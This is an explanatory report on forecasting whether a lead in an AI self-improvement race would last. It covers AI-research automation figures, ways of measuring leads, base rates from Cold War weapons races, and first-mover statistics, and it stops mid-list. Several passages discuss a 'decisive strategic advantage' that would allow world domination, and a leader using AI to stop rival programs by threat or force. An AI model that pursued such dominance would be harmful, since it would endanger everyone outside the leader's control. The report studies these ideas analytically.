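# Would a lead in a self-improvement race last? The evidence forecasters have

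## What is being forecast: leads, durability and self-improvement

Large developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use their existing systems every day to build the next ones. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI agents write code, start experiments and check results. (An agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a computer's command line.) A self-improvement race is a competition between AI developers, or between states, in which each side uses its own AI systems to speed up its AI research.

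Some people expect the first developer that fully automates AI research to gain a permanent lead, while others expect rivals to catch up. To put a probability on either outcome, a forecaster has to know how far the automation has gone, what counts as a lead, and which observable event would settle the question.

### What AI systems do in AI research

In *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Claude does a large share of the engineering, and by May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

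In research, Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark warn that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is not an estimate of how much faster real training runs have become.

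Choosing a direction is harder for the models. Favaro and Clark describe a test on 129 moments in work sessions at which an Anthropic researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20%. The 64% therefore shows that the models are good at finding a way out of human mistakes, but not that their judgment is better overall.

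Both companies publish a number for how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

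Anthropic's number comes from its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at that level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

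OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is ahead. OpenAI's figure is a success rate on tasks that its researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's is a share of all the work it measured, which the company inferred from internal records such as Slack messages. Neither figure measures how much faster research now goes, which has to be estimated separately. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy research institute RAND, note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

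### What full automation would add

Developers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of this trend, but they define it differently. OpenAI defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which by that definition began years ago. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which nobody has built.

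The difference matters because the part of a process that has not sped up limits the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI can do 90 days of a 100-day research project ten times faster, but people must do the other 10 days' work at their own pace. The project now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes a little over five times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 10 days. Anthropic has already met this limit, because human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks.

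Full automation would remove the 10 days of human work. Most of the remaining time would depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. Delays would then come from busy chips instead of busy staff.

The expected feedback loop is that a better AI system does research faster, and that research produces a still better system. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says that "as AI is doing more of it, it gets faster". The loop need not accelerate, however, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Economists and forecasters express the balance between these two effects as the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research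 effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the doublings come faster and faster when r is above 1 and more and more slowly when it is below 1. Accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of computing hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

### Three ways to measure a lead

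A lead can be measured in at least three ways. The capability gap is the difference or ratio between the leader's and follower's scores on a measure of capability at one moment. The clock-time lead is the time the follower needs, on its present course, to reach the leader's current capability. Catch-up time is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped.

An invented example shows how the capability gap, the clock-time lead and the catch-up time can diverge. On some index of capability the leader scores 40 and the follower 30, and the follower gains 10 points a year through its own research. The capability gap is 10 points, and the clock-time lead and the catch-up time are both 12 months. A year later both are improving faster. The leader is at 70 and the follower at 50, and the follower now gains 40 points a year, 24 of them from methods that leak out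 with each of the leader's new releases. If the leader stopped and released nothing more, the follower would gain only 16 points a year, from its own research.

| | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 40 | 70 |
| Follower's score | 30 | 50 |
| Follower's speed, points a year | 10 | 40 |
| Capability gap, points | 10 | 20 |
| Clock-time lead, months | 12 | 6 |
| Catch-up time, months | 12 | 15 |

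For the same two companies in the same year, the gap has doubled, the clock-time lead has halved and the catch-up time has grown by a quarter. Under other assumptions the catch-up time could have fallen, for instance if a leader that has stopped improving is easier to copy than one that is still improving.

### When is a lead "durable"?

A newspaper could report the example above as a leader pulling away or as a follower closing in, and be right both times. The sentence "the lead was durable" is neither true nor false until somebody names a period, a rival and a measure. A durable lead, properly speaking, is one that the leader still holds after a stated period or past a stated event. Here are three ways to make the question precise:

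- Will the firm that has the highest score on a named index today also have the highest score two years from today?
- Will the gap between that firm and a named rival, on the same index, be wider a year from today than it is now?
- Is it the case that no rival can ever catch up with that firm?

The question about rank is the easiest to settle, but its author still has to decide how to treat a tie, and whether a firm counts as "still first" if it lost the top place for six months and won it back. The answer can be yes even if the lead has shrunk to almost nothing.

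The question about the gap also needs to specify whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. If the scores go from 40 and 30 to 60 and 48, the difference grows from 10 points to 12, while the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.25. Neither measure is obviously right for index scores whose units have no natural meaning.

A single successful rival would answer the question about all future rivals with a no, but no observer could ever confirm a yes. Because the question is about whether rivals can catch up, even a century without a successful one would leave open the possibility that someone could have caught up and did not try. Forecasters who care about permanence usually need a substitute question, such as whether any rival draws level within ten years.

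The answers to the three questions constrain one another only loosely. A permanent lead implies that the same firm is still first in two years, so permanence can't be more probable than the two-year outcome. But a permanent lead need not widen, because a leader can stay ahead forever by a shrinking margin. A forecast of "30% for a durable lead" might refer to any of the three questions.

### Firms and states

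The leader in these questions can be a company or a country, and the answers may differ between the two. If American firms swapped first place with one another every six months, the United States would keep its lead even though no firm held one for a year.

Knowledge also spreads differently between states than between firms. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's knowledge to followers through publication, products, staff moves, imitation or theft. An engineer can change employers within one city far more easily than between rival powers. But a state has means that a firm lacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series Situational Awareness that China could compete with the United States by building power supply faster and stealing the algorithms of American laboratories.

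### Decisive advantages

People often care about a lead because of what its holder could do with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. Such an advantage does not require a durable lead. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress is fast enough, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. The holder would have to act within that time. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe how the leader might use its advantage to stop all other AI programs by threat or force, which would make a short lead permanent. It is just as possible for a lead to last without being decisive, since a firm could stay three months ahead of its rivals for a decade and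 never be able to dominate anyone.

RAND's term "decisive economic advantage" describes a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore balance. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model of two competing economies to look for the conditions that produce it. Sytsma calls the resulting dominance "lasting" and falling behind "essentially permanent", so persistence is part of the description of the outcome. But the regime does not require a long-held lead. It depends on the direction of the feedback, and it can begin while the lead is recent and modest. Sytsma also finds that early action by the follower can delay or prevent some forms of it, so a forecaster who sees the feedback running today still has to ask whether the lead will exist on a given date.

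### Two expectations

Sytsma states the view that leads erode: "rivals can invest, imitate, and reallocate resources, so early advantages tend to erode". On this view, AI may transform the economy and still spread like earlier technologies, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. Aschenbrenner believes leads can be decisive, but he gives some of the most concrete reasons to expect them to vanish. He expected China to "simply steal the key algorithmic ingredients" unless American laboratories tightened their security. He also recalled that OpenAI had looked far ahead of Google in late 2022, but that Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

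The opposing view is that self-improvement makes leads compound. Amadori and colleagues collect several statements of it. Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025/26 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In an essay about the United States and China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Aschenbrenner wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do most of the work people do.

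Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such statements. Once AI systems do the research, the pace of progress depends on how good the best available systems are at it. The developer with the better system therefore progresses faster, the gap grows, and a small lead at this threshold becomes insurmountable. The argument assumes that compute does not limit the leader and that the leader's discoveries do not reach the follower. Even under these assumptions, the lead could grow in capability without growing in time. If a follower crosses the threshold three months after the leader and then moves along the same accelerating curve, the capability gap becomes enormous, but the follower is still three months behind. The lead in time grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, for example because it has less compute or because the leader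 interferes.

### Base rates and calibration

The two camps also disagree about which past cases are relevant. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in those cases. Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

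Forecasters who expect diffusion will group AI with earlier technologies and use how often their pioneers stayed ahead as a base rate. Those who expect compounding will reply that none of those technologies did its own research and development. If they are right, every historical base rate is less reliable, but their argument does not provide a number to replace it.

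## Past races between states for strategic technologies

Races between states for weapons and rockets are an obvious reference class for a self-improvement race. The governments knew that the technology mattered, spent heavily on it and tried to keep their methods secret, and historians can date most of the milestones to the month. In most of these races the second state reached the same milestone within five years, but in a few the first kept its lead for decades.

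### How long the second state took

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares six technologies that the rival superpowers considered strategically important. The follower arrived about 49 months after the leader with the atomic bomb, 36 months with the hydrogen bomb, 4 months with the satellite, 1 month with the first person in space, 4 months with the intercontinental ballistic missile and 60 months with the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and aims each at a separate target. The table adds the all-big-gun battleship, the crewed Moon landing and the stealth aircraft. Each lag is the lead, in calendar time, that the first state turned out to have had on the day it arrived.

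| Technology | First state | Next state | Lag | Did the first state stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, by 1909–11 | 3–5 years | In number of ships, but not in quality |
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months | In number of warheads, until the late 1970s |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 months | In number of warheads, until the late 1970s |
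| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | In weight for some years, in number for less than one |
| ICBM in service | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | In number of missiles, until about 1970 |
| Person in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 month | Until the mid-1960s |
| Crewed Moon landing | US, July 1969 | None | 57 years so far | Yes, though its own landings ended in 1972 |
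| MIRV | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | In number of warheads, for a few more years |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | US, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years | Yes, in quality |

Which state came first can depend on the event a forecaster picks. NTI's *ICBM Development*, a preliminary table from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the first Soviet ICBM test to 1957 and the first American ones to 1957–59. It dates the first American deployment to 1959 and the first Soviet deployment to 1964, though Bostrom gives 1960 for the Soviet deployment. The Soviet Union therefore led in testing, but the United States led in deployment, by four months on Bostrom's date or about five years on NTI's. The size of the American lead on the hydrogen bomb also depends on the event chosen. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion but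 drew most of its energy from fission. It did not test a true two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion in a separate part of the weapon, until 1955.

A state could also lose its monopoly and keep its advantage. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, less than most American estimates at the time had predicted, but the United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union for about three decades. In 1950 it had roughly 300 and the Soviet Union had 5. By 1965 they had about 31,000 and 6,000. The ratio had fallen from 60 to 5, but the difference had grown from under 300 warheads to 25,000. The Soviet stockpile became larger than the American one in the late 1970s. States that built the bomb later never came close to either country's stockpile. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that states built some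 125,000 warheads between 1945 and 2013, about 97% of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

The American nuclear monopoly ended partly because the United States did not try to make it permanent. According to Bostrom, Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and Stalin rejected it. A strike might not have worked, since the United States had only a couple of bombs at the end of 1945 and only about 300 five years later. Even so, the four-year lag is evidence of how fast the Soviet Union could catch up with a leader that did not interfere.

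The Soviet Union reached space first but lost its advantage sooner. The United States launched more satellites in 1958, although the Soviet ones were much heavier, and landed people on the Moon in 1969. No other country has done so. The American lead has lasted 57 years largely because the race ended. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights, the Soviet government gave up in the 1970s, and the United States stopped its landings after December 1972.

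Bostrom concludes that followers in strategically significant projects typically lag the leader by a few months to a few years. Older lags were far longer. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and it was making porcelain by about 600, which Europeans mastered only in the eighteenth century. He compares the modern lags with the length of a "takeoff", his term for AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A leader could finish a takeoff of days or weeks before a follower with a typical lag began its own, but several projects could go through a takeoff together if it took decades.

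### What shortened and lengthened the lag

The race for the atomic bomb is the best documented of these. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls it "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb. The history of their attempts helps separate the effects of spying, industrial capacity, and knowing that a bomb was possible.

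Soviet atomic spying yielded about 10,000 typewritten pages, by one Soviet estimate. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British government's secret study of the bomb, about two months after its completion. Other reports corrected Soviet errors. For example, Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium is mixed uniformly with the material that slows the neutrons, and had concluded that such reactors needed enriched uranium. In 1943 they learned from spies that Western teams were using natural uranium, looked again, and almost immediately found the arrangement that worked, with lumps of uranium spaced through the material. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If so, without it the first Soviet bomb would have come five to six years after the American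 one instead of four.

Knowing that a bomb was possible also mattered. Before 1945 nobody knew whether building one would take years or decades, so every government that invested risked spending a fortune for nothing. The Soviet Union scaled up its project in 1942, when it knew that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. A state that uses a new weapon reveals that the weapon is possible. Even hiding the research gave a clue to its existence, because in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals.

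The need for industrial capacity slowed the Soviet Union's attempt to match the American atomic bomb. The American programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, about two-thirds of it on building facilities, and employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. Ord puts all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, at only 8% of the cost. Spies could pass on what the scientists had found, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants and find its own uranium. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Uranium was so scarce that the stock the Soviets seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

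In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans on the theory of the atomic bomb, but Britain lacked the capacity to build one. The British scientists pointed out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme had failed to see for two years. They estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, seven years after the United States.

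Ord guesses that even a group with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it drew on communist sympathisers who may have no modern counterpart. Even with their help, on the estimates above, theft removed only one or two years from a lag of five or six, and the Soviet Union had to do the rest of the work itself. In AI the closest counterpart to the uranium plants is computing hardware, which a rival cannot steal over a network.

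### Leads that lasted decades

The United States has had a much longer lead in stealth aircraft. It put the F-117 into service in 1983, and no rival had a stealth combat aircraft in service until China introduced the J-20 in 2017. The lead is 12 years if measured from the F-22, the closest American counterpart of the J-20.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, attribute leads in military technology to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each component can interfere with the others, so most of the difficulty is in making them work together.

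Copying a foreign weapon requires what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, machine tools, skilled workers and experience a country needs to use somebody else's designs. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. From the 1990s, the United States had trouble reproducing Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because few records of the process existed and most of the experts had retired or left. Reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million. A defector cannot supply much of this knowledge either, because it is spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and each knew only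 a fraction of it.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience building warships and its navy at first ignored intelligence about the new design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate, 2.45% of shots for the British and 2.3% for the Germans. China should have found it easier to match the F-22, because its economy grew by about 3,000% between 1991 and 2017, against 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916, and it had far better access to foreign technology. Some of that access was illicit. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), which quotes the two scholars, hackers broke into American systems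 in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged the Chinese stealth fighter still inferior twenty years after the programme began.

Jet engines were even harder to develop. In a 2019 interview with Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that China had been working on such engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the past decade, but that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Engines are especially hard to copy because they must be so reliable. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of a single-engine fighter such as the F-35, for which even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable.

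The comparison of Germany with China uses different starting points. Germany's three to five years run from the completion of Dreadnought, but China's twenty years run from the start of its own programme. Only 13 years passed between the F-22's entry into service in 2005 and the end of the study in 2018. That is still far longer than Germany needed, but two cases cannot establish that complexity was the cause. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critique in The Diplomat, points to other barriers, such as export controls and intellectual property law, and criticises Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade.

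China is still trying to match American stealth aircraft. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes the newer Chinese J-35 as closely copying the F-35's appearance but putting hardware performance ahead of the adaptable software American pilots rely on. If that is right, China now has stealth aircraft, but they don't yet work as well as American ones.

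A rival may also build a weapon but fail to use it well. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. Innovations spread more slowly the more money or organisational change they require. His example is the aircraft carrier. Aljundi's review of the book, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, recounts that the Soviet Union had money and naval experts but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, partly because it could not meet the organisational demands of running such a navy. Horowitz thinks that hardware itself is fairly easy to copy, while Gilli and Gilli think that building it is now the main obstacle. The difference matters most to a forecaster when the hardware is for sale, because a rival that can buy it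 avoids the difficulty of building it but still needs the money and organisational changes that Horowitz describes.

### A worked base rate

In the table's eight rows from the battleship to the MIRV, the first state to arrive was still alone ten years later only once, with the Moon landing. That is a raw frequency of 12.5%, but eight cases are too few for a forecaster to take that figure at face value as a probability.

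A standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every underlying rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before any cases are counted. After *s* lasting leads in *n* cases, the average of the updated distribution is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. With one lasting lead in eight cases, the formula gives (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 20%. The updated distribution is Beta with parameters 2 and 8, and 95% of it lies between about 3% and 48%. Eight cases are therefore enough to rule out the claim that such leads nearly always last, but not to tell whether they last 1 time in 20 or 2 times in 5.

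Changing the treatment of a single case moves the estimate a good deal:

| Treatment | Lasting leads | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 of 8 | 20% | 3–48% |
| Leave out the Moon landing, since the rival gave up | 0 of 7 | 11% | 0.3–37% |
| Judge the atomic bomb by number of warheads | 2 of 8 | 30% | 7–60% |
| Add stealth aircraft as a ninth case | 2 of 9 | 27% | 7–56% |

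Each of these choices is defensible. A forecaster who judges the atomic bomb by the number of warheads should apply the same measure to the other rows. Britain stayed ahead in battleships for more than a decade after 1906, and the United States stayed ahead in warheads for more than a decade after its first hydrogen bomb. At least 4 of the 8 leads then count as lasting, which gives an estimate of 50%. The evidence has not changed, but the question is now who had the most of a technology rather than whether anyone else had it.

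The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes the cases are independent. Seven of the eight are contests between the United States and the Soviet Union within 30 years, and several shared the same equipment. The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, also launched the first satellite, and a version of it carried the first person into space. If the Soviet rocket programme had been a few years slower, three rows would have changed together.

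### Races that are missing and races that are still running

A list of famous races is not a random sample of technologies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people remember the nuclear race because a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. Close contests also make better history than uncontested ones. A lead that no rival seriously challenged has no second date to put in a table, and few people would call it a race. The list above omits the aircraft carrier for this reason. If it had also missed four leads that lasted more than a decade, adding them would bring the count of such leads to 5 of 12 and the estimate to 43%.

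Uncontested leads do not always belong in the list, however. Some last because rivals do not think the prize is worth the cost, as happened with the Moon. Several companies and at least two states are now spending heavily to reach the frontier of AI, so the most relevant cases are those in which a capable rival kept trying. Using only those cases removes the Moon landing, which lowers the estimate, but it might also add stealth aircraft, which would raise it again.

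Leads that have not ended yet cause a different problem, which statisticians call censoring, because only their minimum length is known. A forecaster who averages only the seven finished leads among the eight, counting the battleship lead as four years, gets about 29 months. The lead from the Moon landing had lasted 689 months by December 2026. Including it raises the average to more than nine years, and the average will keep rising until somebody else lands there. The median rises only from 36 to 42 months.

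Censoring also distorts the estimated share of leads that last ten years. A lead that began in 2020 and ended in 2023 already counts as a failure, but one that began in 2020 and still holds cannot count as a success until 2030. Including recent leads whose outcomes are known would therefore add only failures. The forecaster should either leave out all leads that began less than ten years ago or use survival analysis, which can include the years an ongoing lead has lasted so far.

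### Weapons that did no research

None of the technologies in these races took over the work of designing its successor. The first atomic bombs gave American physicists test data, but people designed the hydrogen bomb. The speed of weapons research after 1945 depended on money, staff and factories in both countries, and owning the better bomb did not make scientists think faster. The lags in the table therefore measure how quickly followers caught up with leaders whose technology did not improve itself.

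AI might change how knowledge spreads as well as how fast research goes. Gilli and Gilli's explanation of long leads depends on know-how spread across thousands of engineers. If an AI system did the research, much of that know-how would be in the model's files, and a thief with enough computing power could copy and run the whole model. Bostrom, however, expects fewer leaks through staff, because an AI system has no disgruntled employees whom a competitor could poach or bribe. We can't tell from past races which effect would be larger, because in all of them the knowledge was held by people.

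*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that the owners of a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is more useful at a larger scale, and that anyone who expects AI to be an exception must explain why. Self-improvement is the main candidate for such a reason. Alexander accepts that a feedback loop could make six months decisive, but doubts that it will happen while computing power is the limit. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looks for a precedent in the Industrial Revolution rather than in weapons races.

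A forecaster who is unsure whether the feedback will matter can combine the two possibilities. In the worked example, the chance of a ten-year lead is 20% without strong feedback. If there is a 50% chance of strong feedback, and such a lead has a 60% chance with it, the overall probability is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. If feedback raises the chance only to 30%, the overall probability is 25%. The 20% is an uncertain estimate based on past races between states, but the estimate for a world with strong feedback has to come from theory and measurements of AI itself.

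## Statistics on first movers and imitators in industry

Forecasters have eight or nine races between states to study, and the famous ones are not a random sample. Markets provide many more cases. Economists and marketing researchers have studied hundreds of products to find out whether the first firm in a market stays ahead, how soon rivals follow, and what it costs them to copy. The products include dishwashers, medicines and memory chips, so the results apply to AI only as far as the same mechanisms operate there.

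### How often pioneers fail

In the 1980s most of the evidence favoured pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies reported on their own businesses. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of 29%, and almost half led their markets. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* checked 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 and found that 19 still did.

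Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that such sources overstated pioneers' success. They used accounts written while each market was forming, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books, to identify the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories. The main results cover 36 categories, because the other 14, such as soap and tea, began too long ago to trace.

| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
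|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still market leader | Almost half | 11% | 53% |
| Failed | Not recorded | 47% | 8% |

A pioneer "failed" if its brand stopped selling in the category, which happened in 17 of the 36 categories. Only four pioneers still led: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in colas, RCA in colour televisions and Bell in telephones. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer led for a median of five years. Among pioneers of durable goods, 67% failed, compared with 28% for nondurable goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables.

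The "early leader" is the firm with the largest market share when a category's sales first began to grow quickly. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in the post-war categories. For example, Remington-Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, IBM made its first sale in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated the market.

A forecaster who wants a base rate from this work has to decide whether today's leading AI developer is more like a pioneer or an early leader, because 11% of pioneers were still in the lead, compared with 53% of early leaders. AI sales are already growing fast, which suggests that the early leader is the better comparison. But the choice of categories may have inflated the 53% figure, since 12 of the 36 came from the *Advertising Age* list of long-lived leaders and another seven had famous pioneers. In the remaining 17 categories,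 47% of the early leaders still led.

### Why the earlier surveys overstated pioneers' success

PIMS contained only businesses that still existed, so its average market share for pioneers left out those that had failed. This is survivor bias, and Golder and Tellis's figures give an estimate of its size. Their 19 surviving pioneers held 19% of their markets on average. Counting the 17 failures as zero lowers the average to 19/36 × 19%, or about 10%. Leaving out the failures therefore accounts for about 9 of the 19 percentage points between this 10% average and the one in PIMS.

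Most of the other 10 points probably come from firms that described themselves as pioneers when they were not. One person in each business answered the PIMS question, often decades after the events, and could describe the firm as "one of the pioneers in first developing such products or services". About 52% of the businesses chose that description, including several competitors in the same category. People also tend to remember the winner as the pioneer. One influential earlier study named Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years before it. Many people think of Apple as the pioneer of the personal computer, but MITS was selling one earlier. The *Advertising Age* list has a related flaw, since it began with brands that were already leaders in 1923. The pioneer still led in one of the 12 categories on the list that Golder and Tellis could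 trace.

One critic interviewed by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Others dispute where one market ends and the next begins. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, since about 30 manufacturers were already in the business when it arrived in 1959. The handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) counts Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Reclassifying Xerox as a pioneer would raise the share of pioneers still in the lead from 4 in 36 (11%) to 5 in 36 (14%). Golder and Tellis acknowledge that their data are biased in pioneers' favour, because they chose only categories that became established and so also left out firms that pioneered products nobody wanted.

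Neither kind of study separates the effect of moving first from the effect of a firm's skill. A skilled firm is more likely both to enter a market early and to do well afterwards. One of the PIMS studies found that the advantage of pioneering disappeared after adjustment for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. An AI developer that leads because of its staff and money may keep its lead, but succeeding first would not be the reason.

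### How quickly rivals enter and copy

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a new product's commercial introduction and the entry of its first competitor for 46 major innovations. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. A pioneer can keep its lead after competitors enter, as happened with the atomic bomb, so 3.4 years is closer to a lower bound on how long the pioneers of that period stayed ahead.

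Economists have also measured the cost of copying. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises a study he published with two colleagues in 1981 of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They counted all of an imitator's costs, from applied research and prototypes to factories and the start of marketing, including the cost of inventing around any patent. Imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. A patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six.

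Mansfield reported in 1985 that, according to 100 American firms, rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked leaked within about a year. Using that knowledge takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced citations between firms and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

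Mansfield's averages give a rough estimate of how much a leader's advantage depends on when a rival starts. If the leader spends 36 months developing a product, a rival needs 70% of that time, or about 25 months. A rival that learns of the decision to develop the product after 15 months and starts at once finishes in month 40, four months after the leader's launch. One that waits for the launch and then takes another 12 months to learn the details before starting finishes in month 73, a little over three years behind. The four-month case is probably too optimistic for the rival, since an imitator normally works from a finished product, not a rumour of one.

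### What preserves a lead and what erodes it

Lieberman and Montgomery gave the standard account of why some pioneers keep their position in *First Movers Advantages* (1988). It has three mechanisms:

- Technological leadership. The pioneer has better products or cheaper production, and protects them with patents, with secrecy or by gaining experience faster than rivals can.
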